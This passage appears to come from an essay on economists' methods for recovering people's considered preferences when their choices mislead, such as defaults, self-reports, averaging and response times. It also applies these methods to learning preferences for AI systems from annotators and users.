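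New kinds of data can help more than a longer record of the same choices. If a researcher told both households what their medical bills would be, the impatient one would keep saving 40 and the patient one would raise its savings to 52. Before telling them, she could also ask what they expected to pay. To tell the gym's customers apart, the owner could offer each member a binding booking for an exercise session one period ahead. A member who wants the benefits would value the booking at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and accept about 88 percent of the time, while one who only likes being a member would value it at −0.5 and accept about 38 percent of the time.

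These tests also depend on assumptions. Answering a survey is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, and in principle a household could be lying or have misunderstood the question. But it is much safer to assume that most people answer a simple question about their medical bills honestly than to assume that they have forecast those bills correctly.

A learner could also look at how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move either way. If she were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see whether it matches the bet when it expects to win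 or when it expects to lose. With a human player, the researcher would first have to find out which brain activity represents her estimate of the odds.

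## Methods for recovering normative preferences

Beshears and colleagues describe six methods for estimating what is good for people when their choices may mislead. Each adds something to the record of choices, such as an assumption about how people err or a different kind of behaviour. They consider none of the methods ideal and recommend using them together.

### Structural estimation

Structural estimation starts with a behavioural model that includes people's mistakes. The economist fits the model to data, then applies normative axioms, rules about which of the estimated motives count towards a person's interests. She might estimate how much a worker dislikes risk and how heavily he discounts the future, then respect his attitude to risk but disregard all his discounting except the part that reflects his chance of dying.

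The earlier calculation that split enrolment into the value of a pension plan (0.79) and the effect of the default (1.41) was a small structural model. Anyone who counts only the first number as welfare assumes as an axiom that defaults do not affect what is good for people. A preference learner can do the same by including a term for each known error in its behavioural model and leaving those terms out of the reward function. For example, if it had enough data to estimate a person's present bias, it could value an investment as if she had none. The learner that explained Alice's stop at the doughnut shop used a similar method.

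In principle, this method can correct for all five conditions, but only if someone has described the errors accurately. Economists have formulas for defaults and present bias. Marketing is harder because it works in several ways, each of which would need its own formula. Beshears and colleagues like the method because it makes researchers state their assumptions, but warn that it takes a lot of resources and may fail if the model is wrong. Goldin and Reck add that conclusions about welfare often depend on a choice between models that are hard to distinguish using the data.

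### Active decisions

An employer can also remove the default instead of modelling it, by requiring an active decision in which employees say whether they want to join the pension plan. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studies a large American financial company that had introduced this rule unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating their choice. About 95 percent did so, although there was no penalty for ignoring it. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department sent reminders. The company left the remaining 5 percent out of the plan, so there was still a default, but it was not publicised.

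The company then moved enrolment to a telephone line, and employees who never called were not enrolled. Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 people who had joined the company in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 who joined in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second had enrolled. Enrolment was higher still at companies that tried automatic enrolment, which this company did not do during the study. Beshears and colleagues conclude that active decisions lead to an enrolment rate between those of opt-in and opt-out, slightly closer to opt-out.

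The 1998 group took 30 months to reach the enrolment level the 1997 group reached after three. The contribution rates people chose on the form were also close to those that similar employees reached after 30 months under the telephone system, and no more erratic. The form therefore seems to have sped up decisions that many people would have made anyway. The telephone system came with new funds and the option to borrow from the account, which probably made the plan more attractive and hid part of the form's effect. But employees who declined on the form expected to wait until January for another chance, which may have pushed some to join at once. That could explain a gap for a year at most, and enrolment still differed by 17 percentage points after two years.

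A reminder alone would probably have done less. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not enrolled. Of those who answered, 3.3 percent joined the plan in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who did not answer.

Requiring an active decision corrects for passive choice and for the procrastination that present bias causes. It does not correct for marketing or inexperience, and it can worsen errors caused by complexity by forcing people to answer a question they do not understand. Carroll and colleagues therefore think it suits contribution rates better than investments, where they prefer a well-chosen default. Employees seem to have a reasonable idea of how much to save. In one survey, their ideal rate averaged 14 percent of pay, close to what many financial experts would recommend.

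A video platform could apply the method by asking a sample of viewers whether to play another clip, and learning from their answers instead of from what they watch on autoplay. It should treat a viewer who ignores the question as missing data, since counting silence as a "no" would create another hidden default. But if the platform asked often, people would learn to tap whatever closes the window fastest. Even a careful answer may reflect an earlier default, as it did among the savers in Afghanistan.

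### Choices after long experience

Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to the choices of long-serving workers, who have had time to learn and to act. They call these asymptotic choices. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the gap in enrolment between the two groups shrank from 28 percentage points after three months to 5 after three and a half years, so the enrolment procedure affected later choices much less. But people who joined this plan rarely stopped contributing, so the figures cannot show how many would have left if leaving had taken no effort.

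Waiting corrects for delays caused by defaults and procrastination, and for inexperience when mistakes have quick and visible results, as with credit card fees. It does not help with decisions people make only once. It also does little about habits or marketing. For example, someone who has smoked for 30 years has plenty of experience and may still wish she had never started.

A preference learner could give more weight to a user's hundredth choice than to her first, or ask her to rate a choice once she knows how it turned out. RLHS imitates the second method by simulating outcomes. The learner would also need to track users who left, because those who remain after three years are probably more satisfied than the rest.

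### Averages

Averaging many people's choices removes some errors and leaves others:

average choice = average ideal + shared error + average individual error

Individual errors mostly cancel in an average if they are independent and centred on zero. If their standard deviation is σ, the average error over n people will typically be about σ/√n. Suppose workers misjudge their ideal contribution rate with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, some too high and some too low. The average error across 100 workers will typically be about 0.4 points, and across 10,000 workers about 0.04.

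Averaging the choices of more people does not reduce an error they share, such as workers' belief that their employer's stock is safe. If the ideal holding were 5 percent of savings and this error added 15 percentage points, the average holding would be near 20 percent, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

Averaging people's choices corrects for the noise that complexity and inexperience add. It does not remove the effects of defaults, marketing and present bias, which push most people in the same direction. It also hides differences between people, so Beshears and colleagues would not force anyone to do what the average person does. They suggest telling people what their peers choose, or using the average as a default.

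RLHF already averages annotators' judgments, because the reward model fits a single set of scores to comparisons from many annotators. Any error the annotators share will remain in those scores.

### Self-reports

Beshears and colleagues argue that what people say about their preferences can help predict what they do. Economists have traditionally distrusted such statements because, unlike choices, they have no consequences, but Beshears and colleagues reply that people sometimes act for show too. They cite figures showing that 70 percent of American smokers wanted to quit and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. A learner with data only on these smokers' purchases would conclude that they wanted to smoke.

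Researchers can also ask people about their preferences when there is no choice to observe. For example, they can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat. Self-reports help most with intertemporal and passive choice, because people often know what they would rather be doing, as did the employees who said they saved too little. They help less with mistakes caused by complexity, inexperience and marketing, because people cannot report a mistake they have not noticed, though they can say that they feel unsure.

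A learner could survey a sample of users and fit one model to both their answers and their behaviour. If the model allowed for different errors in each, neither would automatically override the other.

### Informed choosers

Experts can help by giving advice and by making choices that others can learn from. Goldin and Reck cite studies that use informed people's choices as a guide to everyone else's, including one on whether pharmacists pay extra for branded medicine and one on how doctors treat other doctors who are giving birth. Experts should be less prone to errors caused by complexity, inexperience and marketing. But they can be as prone to impatience and inertia as anyone else, and they may want different things from other people, perhaps because they earn more.

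Beshears and colleagues would give the most weight to people with substantial training and no conflict of interest. A short lesson is a poor substitute for that training. In one study they cite, researchers sent employees who had not joined their pension plan a two-page survey explaining the employer's match. The survey did not lead them to enrol, even though those over 59½ were giving up a free gain, since they could have withdrawn the money without a penalty.

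A chatbot developer can apply the method by having doctors rate medical answers and programmers rate code. But a doctor who knows how much longer patients live after an operation does not know how much pain a particular patient would accept for the extra time. Experts' ratings are therefore better evidence about the facts than about how to weigh them, and a single rating usually combines judgments about both.

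### Comparing choices under two defaults

Goldin and Reck's method relies on people who resist the default. It has four assumptions:

1. Frame separability: the frame does not affect which option a person prefers.
2. Frame exogeneity: the frame a person faces is unrelated to how she would choose under each frame, as when a company assigns frames at random.
3. The consistency principle: people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option.
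4. Frame monotonicity: if a frame changes people's choices, it pushes them all in the same direction.

In one example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. Forty percent of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. The company sees each customer under only one of these rules.

Someone who shares under the opt-in rule has gone against the default. By the fourth assumption, she would also share under the opt-out rule, so she is consistent. The 35 percent who refuse under the opt-out rule are consistent for the same reason. The second assumption makes the two groups comparable, so the company can combine these figures:

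| Type of customer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would share under both rules | 40% |
| Would refuse under both rules | 35% |
| Would follow the default | 25% |

Altogether, 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and about 53 percent of those (40/75) prefer sharing. Among all customers, the figure is 40 percent if nobody who follows the default prefers sharing, and 65 percent if everyone who follows it does. Without the fourth assumption, some customers could do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, and the figure for all customers could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent.

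The 53 percent may not hold for all customers, because consistent and inconsistent choosers may want different things. Customers who value privacy may feel strongly enough to resist any default, while those who would rather share may not care much and do whatever is easiest. The consistent group would then underrepresent people who prefer sharing. The bias could also go the other way. A majority of all customers prefer sharing only if more than 40 percent of those who follow the default do, and the data provide no evidence about that share.

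One remedy is to vary how easy it is to choose well. Suppose the company gives some customers a simpler form, and 45 percent of them share under the opt-in rule and 50 percent under the opt-out rule. Then 95 percent are consistent, and the share of all customers who prefer sharing must be between 45 and 50 percent. The simpler form made another 20 percent of customers consistent, and only a quarter of them preferred sharing. So the 53 percent majority among the original consistent choosers was misleading. This reasoning assumes that the simpler form helps people choose without changing which option they prefer.

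Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American company where 49.1 percent of new employees joined the pension plan under an opt-in rule and 85.9 percent under automatic enrolment. About 63 percent of employees chose consistently, and 78 percent of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about the others:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
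|---|---|
| None | 49–86% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| They follow it because they have little at stake | 69% |

The second assumption in the table is probably wrong. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Still, all three point estimates show a clear majority for enrolment.

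The method removes only bias that makes people choose differently in different frames. If present bias keeps some employees out of the plan under both rules, they will look like people who prefer not to save. Others may have a sound reason to stay out, because employees who left within two years were not entitled to the employer's match.

A developer could use the same method on annotators who tend to favour whichever response they read first. Suppose 70 percent choose response A when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. Then 80 percent of annotators are consistent, and 62.5 percent of those prefer A.

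### Inferring mental states

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that many algorithms predict what people will do, although the algorithms' purpose requires knowing what people think or want. It compares inferring these mental states from behavior to using sonar, where a submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return and uses the physics of sound in water to work out how far away an object is. Inferring what someone wants from their clicks also requires a theory of how the two are connected, even though clicks seem easier to interpret than echoes.

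Developers usually train software that reads X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so software that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would copy the errors they make when tired. To correct for this, developers would have to know that fatigue matters and record how long each radiologist had been working. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical software that makes this correction. Engineers have had more success with a similar problem in search engines. They have improved rankings by allowing for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one is better.

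Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Writing a comment is more deliberate than clicking, so if a type of post attracts many clicks but few comments, people may be clicking on it out of habit. Giving more weight to comments would reduce the influence of habit but not remove it. To estimate what people would do if they thought even more carefully than they do when commenting, a platform would need a psychological model that holds beyond the range of its data.

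They also propose combining clicks with a small survey of people's considered preferences. Suppose users click on 20 percent of both cooking and celebrity posts, and a survey finds that they are glad of 80 percent of their clicks on cooking posts and 30 percent of their clicks on celebrity posts. The platform could multiply these rates to score cooking posts at 0.16 and celebrity posts at 0.06, even for users it had not surveyed. This takes far fewer answers than ranking each user's feed by her own stated preferences, as the Twitter study did. But it assumes that the surveyed users resemble the others, and that their answers would stay the same once the platform showed them different posts.

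In 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning in this way. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. In a note, they accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Their proposal therefore does not depend on an inner rational agent, though it assumes that deliberation would usually lead to an answer.

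### Response times

How long a person takes to choose can show how hard she found the choice. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for decisions between two options, she gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a certain amount. If one option is much better for her, she usually decides sooner. If response times are ignored, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula.

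Response times could correct an error that arises when a learner averages over annotators whose preferences differ in strength. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer response A by 1 and 30 percent prefer response B by 4. With β = 1, the first group chooses A 73 percent of the time and the second group chooses it 2 percent of the time. A therefore wins about 52 percent of comparisons, and a learner will score it slightly higher, although B is better by 0.5 on average. Under the drift-diffusion model, the second group would take only about half as long to decide as the first, so a learner could use response times to infer how much stronger the second group's preference is.

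Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and chooses only once. They tested their method on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later payments. It did as well as a method that was given the decision threshold (how much evidence a person needs before choosing) in advance, whereas learning from choices alone left an error that more data did not remove. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. An impulsive annotator decides on less evidence, so the method could misinterpret her quick choices as strong preferences.

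*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times can also reduce the number of choices a learner needs. Because some people are slower than others and some tasks take longer, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In tests with simulated response times, its learner matched the standard method using 61 to 83 percent of the data.

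People may choose slowly because they are nearly indifferent or because the options are hard to understand. A customer comparing a forty-page insurance policy with a short one, for example, may have a clear preference once she has worked through the terms. A learner that treats slowness as a sign of indifference will underrate good policies that are hard to read. Comparing only documents of similar length would reduce this error.

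Quick answers are also ambiguous, because they may reflect a strong preference or no thought at all, as in the rushed film choices that favoured people's own group. An annotator may also approve a false answer quickly because it sounds convincing. Response times therefore help mainly with complexity, and are of little use for defaults, marketing or present bias. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets for training chatbots do not yet include response times, although they would cost almost nothing to record.

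### Asking the same question again

If people's considered answers are noisy, a developer could ask each person several times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such answers are by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs and when they took longer to decide.

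Repeating the questions and taking the majority answer would help if the changes were independent slips. Someone who gives her usual answer 80 percent of the time will give it in at least three out of five attempts about 94 percent of the time. But some participants seemed to change how they decided. When the researchers fitted a model to each session, the models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were. A majority vote would favour the view a person had held in most sessions, even if she had since abandoned it for good reasons.

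Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, in which case the first session is better evidence of their preferences, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the last session is. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers also need people's reasons. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical cases, so doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

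### When to act on the results

Beshears and colleagues propose letting governments and other influential institutions, such as employers, advise people when the various measures of normative preferences tend to agree, as long as people are free to refuse. Under their proposal, the government should withdraw when the measures are ambiguous or conflict. Beshears and colleagues compare this role to that of a doctor, whose patients can ignore her advice. They count an opt-out default as advice, and they cite the American Pension Protection Act of 2006, which promotes automatic enrolment, as a law that many of the measures supported.

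The economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman argued that governments are unlikely to work out what people prefer and choose well for them. Beshears and colleagues agree, and say they would choose consumer autonomy over paternalism if they had to pick. A follower of Hayek might still think their rule allows too much. An opt-out default is more than advice if people do not notice it, as was probably true of many Medicare patients. The measures may also agree with one another because they share an error. For example, workers who believe their employer's stock is safe may hold a lot of it on average, keep it for decades and say they are happy with it.

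Someone who favours more intervention could object that the rule is too timid. Smokers say they would be better off quitting and their doctors advise it, but many go on smoking after decades of experience. The measures conflict, so a government that applied the rule literally would stop advising people to quit. Beshears and colleagues do not say how many measures must agree or how much weight each should get.

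An employer may not be able to stay neutral on pensions, because it still has a default if it takes no position. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) propose choosing the default that the fewest people would opt out of, which an employer can find by experiment or with a simple survey. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, this default is close to the best one for workers when opting out is easy.

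In Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's model, each worker compares the default with her ideal contribution and leaves the default if the gain seems worth the effort. How many people leave would be a poor guide to what the Medicare patients needed, because so few of them left even the worst plans. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also consider fining workers who do not choose and sharing the money among all workers. They acknowledge that this would not work if the hard part is deciding what one wants, because workers could avoid the fine by picking almost anything.

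A developer could apply the rule of Beshears and colleagues to an AI assistant. When a user's choices, her later ratings and expert opinion agree, the assistant could recommend an option and make it easy to decline. When these sources conflict, it could describe the options without recommending one. It would still have to list one first, which may affect what she chooses. If it randomized the order, no option would have an overall advantage from its position, and the developer would have the data to use Goldin and Reck's method.
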